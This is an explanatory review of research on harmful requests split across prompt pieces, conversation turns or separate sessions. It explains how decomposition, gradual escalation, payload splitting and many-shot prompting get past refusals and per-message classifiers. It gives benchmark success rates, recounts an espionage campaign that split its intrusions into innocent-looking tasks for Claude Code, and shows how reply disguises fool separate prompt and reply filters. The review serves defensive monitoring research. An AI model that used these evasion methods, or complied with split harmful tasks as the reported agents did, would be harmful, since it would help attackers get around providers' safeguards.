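# Detecting harmful requests split across fragments, turns or long contexts

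## What is a harmful request that shows only in aggregate?

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as fraud, weapons or attacks on computer systems. Many also use separate software to screen the model's inputs and outputs. Both safeguards work best when a harmful request arrives whole. Someone who expects a refusal can instead split the request across parts of one prompt, messages in a conversation, or several conversations that look unrelated, and the provider then has to recognise it from its parts.

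In the pure case, a task needs three parts, A, B and C, each of which many people request for ordinary reasons, but which together serve a harmful purpose. If the provider refuses A, it mostly turns away honest people, but if it gives one person all three parts, it has supplied everything the task needs. The provider can't tell honest users from dishonest ones by the wording of a request for A, because both can send the same sentence.

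The purpose of a harmless project can also show only in aggregate. Someone planning a surprise party asks, on different days, how to book a room for thirty people, how to word a note that asks its readers to keep a secret, and how to get a friend across town on a Saturday evening without saying why. No question mentions a party, yet anyone who read all three would probably guess. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives a real, harmful example, citing a threat report about people who used language models at each stage of fraudulent job applications. The models drafted cover letters and answered interview questions, as they do every day for honest applicants, and the harm came from using that help to win a remote job under a false identity.

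Not every harmful task can be split this way. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, include a task in their catalogue only if the service refuses a direct request for it, the attacker's own weaker model cannot complete it without the service, and that model can split it into at least two requests that a filter should allow when it judges each one alone. The combined answers must complete the task, but no single answer may do so. The second condition excludes tasks that the attacker's model could complete without the service, because blocking every request for those would prevent no harm.

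### Contexts, monitors and error rates

A language model composes its reply from the text in its context window, which is the text it can consider at one time. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A session is one conversation, or one run of an agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools such as web search). Each session has its own context, which the model does not carry into the next. An account is the identity under which the provider records sessions, and one person may hold several. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), a proposal for detecting misuse across sessions, notes that an attacker can carry information from one conversation to the next, while the agent is "stateless between conversations."

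A monitor is any system beside the model that scores traffic for misuse. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe one by the part of the record it reads, the points at which it produces a score, and the rule that turns what it reads into that score. Monitors differ most obviously in their raw material:

- A text classifier reads words, and is often a language model itself. It may read only prompts, only replies, or each reply together with the prompt that led to it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's account of its screening system, call this last type an exchange classifier.
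- An activation monitor, or probe, reads the numbers that the deployed model computes internally as it processes text. In the simplest version, the probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability of harm.

Either sort can be stateless or stateful. A stateless monitor judges only the current item, while a stateful one also uses earlier turns of the session or, as Brown and colleagues define it, a store of past queries and replies under a stable account. Monitoring beyond one account requires linkage, which is evidence that separate sessions or accounts belong to one actor.

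Most monitors produce a score, and the provider picks a threshold above which it acts. Recall is the share of harmful cases that score above the threshold, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that score above it. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Providers tend to start from the false positive rate they can accept. For example, Cunningham and colleagues tuned some of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations.

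Such small rates matter because misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate per session flags 90 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in twelve is correct. If half the sessions were harmful, as in many test sets, nearly every flag from the same monitor at the same threshold would be correct. Pramod and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed false positive rate instead of the F1 score, a common summary measure that changes with the proportion of harmful cases.

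The significance of a false positive rate depends on whether it is measured per message, per session or per account. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.1% per message would flag about 2% of harmless sessions of twenty messages and 63% of harmless accounts that send a thousand. Real errors probably cluster on people who work with sensitive subjects, which would lower the account figure but flag the same people repeatedly. A monitor that tracks accounts for months therefore has to be far more accurate per message than one that keeps no history.

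In tests, the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the harmful goal. A matched benign request is a harmless request that resembles a harmful one or asks for the same thing. Including such requests shows whether a monitor has learned to recognise misuse or only a topic.

### Four ways of spreading a request

Payload splitting divides a harmful request into pieces inside one prompt or exchange. Each piece may look innocent, and according to the survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025), the harmful content emerges only when the pieces are put together. In payload splitting, the model under attack puts them together, as the definition in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) makes explicit.

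In gradual escalation, a conversation moves by small steps from harmless to harmful content. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced the best-known example, Crescendo. Crescendo opens with a general question about the subject, and each later message builds on the model's last reply. The method rests on the premise that many safety filters score each message in isolation, which *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of such conversations, states explicitly.

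Many-shot prompting fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern when it reaches the real request. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) connects the technique to long context windows, which are needed to fit enough examples.

Decomposition divides a harmful task into subtasks that are each acceptable, and someone combines the answers afterwards. In Pramod and colleagues' formulation, requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ together suffice for a harmful goal *h*, but no *q*ᵢ suffices alone.

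| Method | Where the parts sit | Does the whole ever stand in one context? | What a monitor must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload splitting | In pieces of one prompt or exchange | Yes, the model joins the pieces there | The full prompt together with the reply |
| Gradual escalation | In successive turns of one session | Yes, by the last turns | The conversation so far, or at the least the late replies in enough context to understand them |
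| Many-shot prompting | In a long run of examples, with the real request at the end | Yes | The whole long prompt, or the reply to the final request |
| Decomposition | In separate requests, within one session or across several sessions or accounts | Only if every request falls in the same session | Everything that one person received, which across sessions requires linkage |

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 attack methods that unfold over several turns or sessions, sorts them by a similar test. A monitor can detect some methods from a single turn and others only from the full session, while methods that split a task over isolated sessions require a monitor that can link those sessions. A method can have several labels in this scheme, and an attacker can combine methods, for example by escalating gradually within each of several separate sessions.

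The word "decomposition" covers two different situations. In the benchmark that Pramod and colleagues built, all the sub-requests arrive in one agent run, and the record continues until the agent carries out the harmful goal, so a monitor that reads the whole record will eventually reach an openly harmful action. Sun and colleagues study attackers who send their requests under identities that the service cannot connect, and who combine the answers elsewhere. Success at detecting attacks within a single run is no evidence that a monitor can detect them across unconnected identities.

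### Concealed content and harmful combinations

A reader who judged every answer correctly, but saw only one answer at a time with its prompt, would catch payload splitting, gradual escalation and many-shot prompting. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that all three attacks succeed only if the model produces an impermissible output, which an output filter could catch. The same reader would miss decomposition, because each answer is acceptable on its own.

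These are different problems for a defender. In the first, the harmful content is present in the traffic, but a filter reads too little of it or reads it without the surrounding text that gives it meaning. Cunningham and colleagues found that people could get past a system that scored prompts and replies separately, either by scattering a request through a longer text or by disguising the reply. Their remedy was to score each reply together with its prompt. Doing that well with little compute is hard, but it is fairly clear that the filter should read more of the text and interpret it better.

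When requests are harmful only in combination, reading each one more carefully doesn't reveal the harm. The monitor has to record what it has already allowed, link the items that went to the same person, and judge whether they are harmful together, even though honest people also ask for some of the same items. If a task is split up within a single session, the monitor can see the whole set without linking anything, but it must still flag a set of requests that each seemed acceptable alone.

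Writers on the subject do not always distinguish decomposition from gradual escalation. Li and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms confined to a single turn are "structurally insufficient" against attacks over many turns. That seems right for decomposition, but it is too strong for gradual escalation, because an accurate filter that read only the final reply could still stop the attack. Reading the whole conversation would let a filter act earlier and give it the evidence it needs to judge borderline replies, but it remains unclear how much a better single-turn filter could do.

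### The early theory

The idea that acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable one received its first formal statement for language models in 2023. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, defined a censorship mechanism as a function that passes a text unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. They then considered an impermissible text *w* that someone can build from permissible expressions *e*₁ to *e*ₙ and a structure *S*, the knowledge of how the expressions fit together:

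*w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)

A user who knows *S* can request each expression in a separate context window. The mechanism checks each expression against the permitted set, without access to the other expressions or to *S*, and correctly passes it. The paper calls this a mosaic prompt. A footnote credits Isaac Asimov with much the same loophole, in a story where several robots together poison a person by each performing an innocent-looking step, although their laws forbid them to harm anyone.

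Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged a limit to the argument, which is that the user must already know *S* and which expressions to ask for. Any text can be split into letters, but a model that supplies letters doesn't help, because the user would need to have the whole text already. When the pieces are larger than letters but smaller than finished sections, the model may contribute more or less of the difficult part, and the theory gives no way to tell how much it contributes to a given task. Glukhov and colleagues left this to case-by-case assessment. They recommended that providers treat the problem as one of computer security, using tools such as access controls and user monitoring, and stop expecting a better classifier to solve it.

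Glukhov and colleagues supplied a measure a year later. They separated two adversaries by what counts as success. A "security adversary" wants the model to produce a particular prohibited output, and either gets it or does not. An "inferential adversary" wants to learn something, and succeeds by degrees, according to how far the model's answers have moved their beliefs toward the right conclusion. For a question with one correct answer, let *p* be the probability that the adversary gives to that answer before the exchange and *p′* the probability afterwards. The leakage is

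*p′* × log(*p′* / *p*)

The logarithm alone gives the same score to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. With natural logarithms, multiplying by the final probability gives the first rise a score of about 1.98 and the second about 0.02. This fits the intuition that an adversary who still knows almost nothing has gained little.

The measure applies to a whole series of answers, and leakage accumulates. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a provider caps the expected leakage of each answer at ε, the total over *k* questions in independent contexts can reach *k*ε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. When that term is zero, a provider that wants to guarantee a fixed total must set ε to that total divided by the number of questions it expects. Caps that tight make the service less useful. In the paper's example, the provider returns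 the model's real answer with some probability *t* and an empty one otherwise, which reduces the service's value to an honest user to a fraction *t* of what it was. Glukhov and colleagues draw a parallel with privacy research, where removing names from a database failed to protect people because a combination of ordinary attributes could still identify them.

The theorem's practical value is less certain. Its guarantee requires the provider to specify in advance which questions are dangerous and what an adversary might already believe. A provider has this information for a multiple-choice test but not for live traffic, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why the trade-off exists than for designing a monitor.

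Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, removed another assumption, that one model performs the whole task. Their adversary has a set of models, chooses a model and a prompt at each step, and succeeds if it obtains an output that passes some test of harmfulness. They observe that many harmful tasks combine difficult but innocent parts with easy but openly harmful ones. The adversary can use a capable model with good safeguards for the difficult parts and a weaker model without such safeguards for the rest. This puts more tasks at risk, because the 2023 argument required every part to be permissible. It also means that a model can contribute to harm without ever producing a harmful output, in which case no improvement in its refusals would help.

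The provider of the capable model may never see the openly harmful part of the task, which would reveal its purpose. The requests it does receive need not even be components of the final product, since Jones and colleagues also consider an adversary who collects solutions to related, harmless problems and lets the weaker model learn from them. A monitor that raises an alarm only after the last piece of a known set arrives could therefore never raise one. Their adversary does have to be limited in some way, or the models would add nothing. The theory does not settle how often such combinations succeed in practice, which is an empirical question.

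### Intent and capability

A monitor can look for signs that a person means harm, or for signs that a person has obtained the means to do it. Even for a single request, these two approaches can give different results. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked for the same technical information, one in neutral language and one phrased a little more suggestively. An earlier OpenAI model answered the first in full and refused the second. It had responded to apparent intent, which depends on wording that the user controls. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) used a test set that varies the intent expressed in a prompt while keeping the underlying task fixed, and found that some models changed their behaviour after minor paraphrases.

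OpenAI responded by training its models to judge the answer more than the asker. Under the revised policy, the model should consider whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", and should still decline if the user states a clear wish to do harm. This improves how models handle a single ambiguous request. It does not catch decomposition, because the model still judges one answer at a time, and the answers to A, B and C each pass.

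Isak and Dressman apply the idea across sessions. They define a capability as something an interaction has actually produced, such as a piece of text or the result of a tool call, that someone can combine with other products into a harmful whole. They argue that a monitor should track capability separately from intent, because a false explanation can change how a request for A looks, but the person still gets A. Capability also accumulates in a way that intent does not. Someone who has obtained A, B and C can combine them into something harmful, even though the three innocent-sounding explanations they gave don't reveal a harmful intent when taken together.

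Capability does not prove intent. A professional whose work requires all three parts will build up the same record as an attacker, so a flag on that record shows only what the person could do. Someone else may state a harmful aim and never obtain anything useful. A provider that acts on capability alone will block some competent, honest people, and one that acts on intent alone will miss anyone who words a request carefully. Matched benign requests are the natural check, and Sun and colleagues use a strict version in which the honest request asks for the same function that the attack needs. The two requests differ only in where the answer goes afterwards, which the service may be unable to observe.

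## How often do spread-out requests succeed where a direct one is refused?

Theory shows that acceptable answers can add up to a harmful result, but not how often an attempt to do this succeeds. In several experiments from 2026, splitting a request usually helped the attacker. The gain ranged from zero to almost seventy percentage points, depending on the model, the task, and what the experimenters counted as success.

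### One task delivered in three ways

Isak and Dressman isolated the effect of splitting most directly. They divided two harmful tasks, building a phishing kit and assembling an incendiary device, into fixed lists of subtasks. They delivered each list in three ways: all in a single prompt, one subtask per turn in a conversation, or one per session with a fresh agent. The fresh agents never saw the earlier conversation and received earlier output only where their subtask needed it. The study tested nine models, with 20 runs for each combination of model, task and delivery method, for a total of 1,080 runs.

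An automated judge scored each run's output against a checklist, and a run succeeded if it earned at least 50% of the points. Average success was 18.7% in a single prompt, 26% over several turns and 37.4% over separate sessions. The subtasks were the same in all three, so the increase from 26% to 37.4% estimates how much an attacker gains when the model's earlier work is no longer in its context. Even the single prompt presented the task as a list of parts, so 18.7% is not the success rate of a direct request.

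In Isak and Dressman's breakdown of failed runs, refusals made up a smaller share when the task was spread over several turns than when it was given in a single prompt, and the smallest share when it was spread over separate sessions. This fits their explanation that a model recognises the purpose of a task more easily when all of its parts are in view.

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Splitting made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, but this alone doesn't show that a model is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the main component of the phishing task in 46.7% of its runs across the three modes, so it may have resisted too little for splitting to matter. GPT-5.6 Sol was more clearly robust, earning no points for producing anything on either task in any mode.

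The order of the success rates is more reliable than the rates themselves. Isak and Dressman call the 50% threshold a convention, and a different threshold would give different rates. Two of the eight points on the phishing checklist are given for leaving something out, and the judge sometimes gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol even though it had produced nothing. A run with no useful output could therefore get half the points needed to count as a success. The main weakness is that there were only two tasks, and more runs would not fix that.

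### Whole tasks and split tasks

The best source for comparing spread-out requests with direct ones is DecompBench, a benchmark that Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built for this purpose and describe in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. It has 253 harmful tasks, such as data theft and financial fraud, for an agent to carry out in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories and a chat service. In one condition, the agent received the whole task in one prompt. In the other, a language model first split the task into subtasks, six on average, and the agent received them one at a time. Its conversation history was cleared after each subtask, so only its changes to the workplace carried over.

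An attempt succeeds in DecompBench only if it passes every checkpoint, each of which tests for a specific change that the completed task must produce. This is much stricter than requiring half of a checklist to be met. If the model refuses any subtask, the whole split task counts as refused.

| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Succeeded, whole task | Succeeded, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
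| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Six of the seven agents almost always failed the tasks when asked directly, but completed them about half the time or more when the requests were split. When a split task failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake operating the software. Isak and Dressman's attacker got nothing from GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the model completed almost half of these split tasks, so a model's resistance to splitting on one kind of task is weak evidence that it will resist on another.

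The two newest closed models completed fewer of the attacker's tasks than their smaller relatives did. After reading through the runs, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking, but their figures suggest that refusals also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 20 percentage points fewer tasks than GPT-5-mini and refused 11 points more, so refusals can account for about half of the gap. By the same calculation, they can account for about a third of the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Recent models seem to recognise more of the fragments, though they still miss most.

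Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three text classifiers on each subtask separately, and the classifiers labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of subtasks benign. Flagging the remaining 3% could still help a defender. With six subtasks per task, a classifier that flagged 3% of subtasks would flag at least one subtask in about one task in six, if the flags were independent. It would presumably also flag some honest work of the same kind, but the benchmark does not measure how often.

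Two features of the design make the results hard to generalise. First, some subtasks refer to a file whose contents reveal the harm, so the instruction looks innocent but the agent can still reach the harmful material. A monitor that also read the files might catch those cases without having to judge a combination of harmless parts. Second, Kothamasu and colleagues wrote their tasks to be easy to split. When they ran three of the same agents on MT-AgentRisk, a set of 365 tasks that other researchers had adapted from existing benchmarks, splitting raised success by 13 to 21 percentage points, from about 30%. DecompBench therefore shows what can happen when a task divides cleanly, which an attacker can't always arrange. An older paper, *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, also reports a high success rate, averaging 87% on GPT-4o for its own set of split tasks.

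### Success over several turns

Researchers have measured gradual escalation for longer, but the published success rates are hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, does not compare them directly because the studies differ in the requests they test, the number of turns they allow, the judges they use and their rules for stopping. *MT-JailBench* (2026) adds that one method may beat another only because it has a larger search budget.

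The number of attempts alone can change the picture. *CoFiBreak* (2026) describes an attack model that its developers trained against one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They then replayed its conversations, unchanged, to larger models that it had never met. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the success rates were:

| Model | One attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
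| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.7% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 89.9% |

The first column gives the success rate for a single conversation, and the second gives the rate for a person who keeps trying, which is probably closer to real misuse. If attempts succeeded independently, a 13.2% success rate would produce at least one success in ten attempts about 76% of the time. The actual figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is much lower, which suggests that the model consistently resists some requests and complies with others fairly easily. Crescendo, an attack from 2024, still reached 10.7% in a single conversation and 40.9% with repeated attempts on the same model. Counting failed attempts per account could help a provider detect this misuse, because most successes in the second column come after at least one failure.

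It is also unclear how much of this success comes from spreading the request out. *PsychJail* (2026) describes an attack that could use up to five turns. On all four target models, the median success came on the first turn and the mean number of turns to success was between 1.20 and 1.37, so a monitor would have gained little from remembering the conversation. *MultiBreak* (2026) offers better evidence that turns matter. It compares adversarial single prompts with multi-turn conversations for the same harmful intents, and the conversations succeeded more often. But it groups the conversations by the number of turns that a successful attack needed, which may favour the conversations in the comparison.

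Two tests found that resistance to attacks in general varies by developer and version, but neither looked specifically at spread-out requests. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tests for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results don't cover techniques that work half the time.

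*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measures success per attempt instead, and counts an attempt as successful only when at least four of five judges rate the result harmful. Persuasion in a single message succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on its successor, Fable 5.1, so newer versions are not reliably safer. On Fable 5.1, the single-message rate was within a percentage point of the rate for an attack that searched through many variants.

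### Do larger models make fragments more dangerous?

A better model gives better answers to innocent questions, and someone could combine those answers into a better harmful result. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Suppose an attacker asks *k* permitted questions in separate sessions and combines the answers. Let *R*(*n*) be the probability that the combination is a forbidden result when the answers come from a model of size *n*. Let *R*\* be the same probability when the answers come from an ideal model that reproduces the patterns in its training data exactly. The excess loss Δ measures how much worse the real model is than the ideal one at predicting answers to such questions. Then

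|*R*(*n*) − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ / 2)

A model that closely imitates its training data on each question must also come close to the ideal model's risk when someone combines the answers. The proof adds up the differences between the real and ideal answers over *k* independent questions, and combining the answers cannot increase that total. Pinsker's inequality then converts the total into a limit on how far the probability of any outcome can differ between the two models.

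With five questions and an excess loss of 0.01, the right-hand side is √0.025, or about 0.16. If the ideal model's answers yielded a forbidden result 40% of the time, the real model's would do so between 24% and 56% of the time. An excess loss of 0.001 would narrow that range to between 35% and 45%.

The bound does not prove that risk rises with scale, as Liao and colleagues point out. It limits how far a model's risk can be from *R*\* in either direction, so a small model whose risk was above *R*\* would have to become safer as its excess loss approached zero. If the training data lacked what is needed to produce a harmful result, *R*\* would be close to zero and improving the model would keep its risk low. The theorem also assumes that larger models imitate the data more closely on the relevant questions. Safety training works against this, because a model that learns to refuse imitates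 its training data less closely.

The bound is also hard to apply in practice, because the excess loss is totalled over a whole answer and so grows with length. An excess of only 0.01 per token (a word or part of one) comes to 1 over an answer of 100 tokens. With five questions, the right-hand side is then about 1.6, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The bound describes a mechanism but is of little use for estimating the risk of a particular model.

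Liao and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment with 600 harmful intents, 50 from each of twelve areas. A 14-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed turned each intent into five neutrally worded questions. Eight models answered the questions, each in isolation, and the 14-billion-parameter model combined each set of answers. Four language models then compared the results in pairs and judged which would give more practical help. A result won if at least three of them agreed. In both families tested, Qwen3 (0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (1, 12 and 27 billion), the larger models could give more help than the smaller ones.

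The four judges often disagreed. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, they all chose the same winner for only 20.5% of the intents, and their agreement was barely better than chance. The judges also scored each combined answer on its own from 0 to 1, and even the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 0.85, against 0.98 for GPT-5.2. If a very small model scores this high, the scale can't distinguish between strong ones. The high scores may also mean that the judges rewarded confident, specific text whether or not it would have worked, and no human expert checked whether it would.

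GPT-5.2 refused outright on only 1.8% of the questions, but it partially refused another 19.2%, declining the harmful purpose while still supplying something relevant. In one example, it declined to help with a deception and then listed what matters in the honest version of the same activity, most of which would also help the deceiver. DeepSeek's chat model refused outright far more often, on 11.1% of the questions, and its combined answers were less helpful to an attacker. Liao and colleagues conclude that partial refusals can leak enough to matter. Their example supports this, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the partial refusals contributed, since GPT-5.2 answered 79% of the questions without any refusal. Even so, a monitor should not assume that a reply gave the attacker nothing because it opens with a polite refusal.

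### Cases outside the laboratory

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers' software divided each intrusion into technical tasks for separate instances of Claude, and each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software tracked the overall operation and collected results across sessions, so no instance had to be given the purpose. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

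Besides splitting up their requests, the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. The account doesn't show how well either method would have worked alone, or how many requests Claude refused.

The case shows that monitoring can work across sessions, but somewhat late. The operation had been running for some time before, in Anthropic's words, "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection." Anthropic's investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them. Joining evidence from many sessions clearly established how large it was. Anthropic does not disclose which signal came first. Activity peaked at several operations per second, so volume alone may have exposed the attackers. A patient person who asked three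 questions in a month would not produce that signal.

A later study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), classified the techniques of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100, but the 30 techniques it used were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk actors, and several low-risk actors used more. The group stood out for how it used an agent to chain the techniques together. A monitor that scored accounts only by the kinds of help they received would have missed this difference. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and had detailed records for, so it can't show how many similar operations went undetected.

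Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that by September 2026 the same way of working had spread to every class of actor the company investigated. One case was a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents rebuilt their malicious software whenever a security product recognised it. Anthropic's account of that case focuses on automation and doesn't say that splitting requests got past Claude's refusals. Isak and Dressman cite other threat reports, including one from OpenAI in 2026, in which attackers used multiple accounts, sessions or models to refine harmful outputs. These cases show that people do spread misuse over many requests, but they don't provide a success rate, because no provider knows how many attempts it failed to notice.

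### Would a weaker model or a search engine do as well?

A sceptic could accept these measurements but doubt that they matter. If each fragment is harmless and easy to find, an attacker could get it from a search engine or from an open model that runs on their own computer and refuses nothing. Monitoring the fragments would then burden honest users and prevent little harm.

Kothamasu and colleagues tested part of this objection. They gave the 253 whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It refused none but also completed none, so a weak model that doesn't refuse is no substitute on tasks of this kind. But they did not give it the split tasks, which are easier. Splitting raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's success rate from 15.7% to 32.0%, although that agent had refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from simpler instructions.

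Stronger open models are a more serious problem for the defender. GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, completed 53.0% of the split tasks, more than either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. An attacker able to run it privately would face no monitor, but would succeed less often than with GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5-mini, which completed between 64% and 68%. Brown and colleagues' *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) uses questions chosen to be too hard for weaker models, but the gain from splitting them still depends on the helper model. Fragments from GPT-5 raised the accuracy of one large open helper, Llama 3.1 405B, by 37 percentage points, but did not improve another, Qwen3-235B. The gains were larger for models that refused more of the direct questions, so part of the apparent gain in knowledge may come from getting around the helper's own refusals.

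Neither study compared the model with a search engine. Liao and colleagues had no baseline, neither a direct request nor a single session, and Isak and Dressman did not test what a person could assemble without a model. The objection that a search engine would do as well is therefore unanswered for tasks that consist of gathering information. It is weaker for tasks that require action, since a search engine can't operate a database or work through a stolen archive, and the espionage group used Claude mainly for that sort of work. Monitoring fragments is most likely to prevent harm where the provider's model can do work that the attacker's own tools cannot, and there is less such work whenever a stronger open model appears.

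## What can a text classifier miss inside a single prompt?

A text classifier can miss payload splitting and many-shot prompting, even though both leave everything a monitor needs in one context and so should be the easiest methods to catch. It may score the pieces separately, or score the reply without the question. If the prompt is long, the classifier may stop before the harmful part, or process so much harmless text that the harmful part hardly affects the score.

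### Pieces that the model puts together

Suppose a prompt contains three fragments in different paragraphs, with an instruction to join them and answer the result. A filter that scores one paragraph at a time gives each fragment a low score. Combining the scores afterwards doesn't help, because their maximum and average are also low.

Seeing the whole prompt helps a filter only if it can join the fragments itself. Providers usually want a filter much smaller than the model it protects, so the model may easily solve a puzzle that the filter cannot. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) gives an example from a defence for web-browsing agents, in which a hostile instruction is scattered across the elements of a web page. The small screening model often failed to assemble the fragments, while a larger model that read the full text stream reconstructed them in 95% of cases.

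As in that example, the pieces can come from sources other than the user. *Agentic AI Security* describes hiring software that joins or summarises the sections of a résumé and so assembles an instruction that an applicant has spread across them. A filter that checks each document on arrival would miss the instruction, so it makes sense to run the filter on the combined text just before the model reads it.

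The same principle applies when someone splits a request between a text and an image. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) describes a defence that transcribes the image and adds the transcript to the text before any guard, or guardrail (a text classifier that labels content safe or unsafe), reads either. The paper also reports a failed attempt to split HarmBench requests into pairs in which each half was harmless alone. Each HarmBench request names one specific harmful thing, and removing the specifics from the text only moved them into the image, where a guard could read them. Tests built from such requests therefore measure whether a filter can find and read a hidden request. A benchmark of halves that are harmful only together would be a harder test, and *Blind, Not Weak* lists it as still missing.

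### Judging the reply with its prompt

Anthropic's first system for blocking such attacks, which Sharma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers*, scored the prompt with one text classifier and the reply with another that did not see the prompt. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow. For its announcement, the company ran 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, but added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries.

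Cunningham and colleagues later reported two ways around this system, scattering the request and disguising the reply. Both exploit the separation. To disguise a reply about a surprise party, for example, a prompt might explain that "tomatoes" will mean guests and "the greenhouse" a restaurant. The model then replies that thirty tomatoes should be in the greenhouse by seven on Saturday. This looks like odd gardening advice unless the classifier also reads the prompt, which shows that it is a party plan.

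The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built as a remedy first scores the prompt on its own. As the model writes its reply, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. It stores its earlier computations so that it doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for each batch. Cunningham and colleagues expected this to help against scattered requests because the model often reassembles the fragments in its reply, in a form that resembles the ciphers their classifiers had already learned to block. They used their existing prompt classifier on whole exchanges and needed no special training method.

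To compare designs, they paid people to look for a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of expected points. An attack counted as high-risk if, on more than five of the questions, it earned at least half the score of a model without safeguards.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused | Relative cost |
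|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, a cascade that starts with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Reading the exchange as a whole roughly halved the rate of high-risk attacks in the first comparison, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally weak and every attempt were independent, the exchange classifier would still come out ahead by at least this much about a quarter of the time. Later systems strengthen the case, since the three designs that read whole exchanges allowed a combined eight high-risk attacks in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. The comparison is still imperfect because the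 payments and questions changed over time and the systems protected different Claude models.

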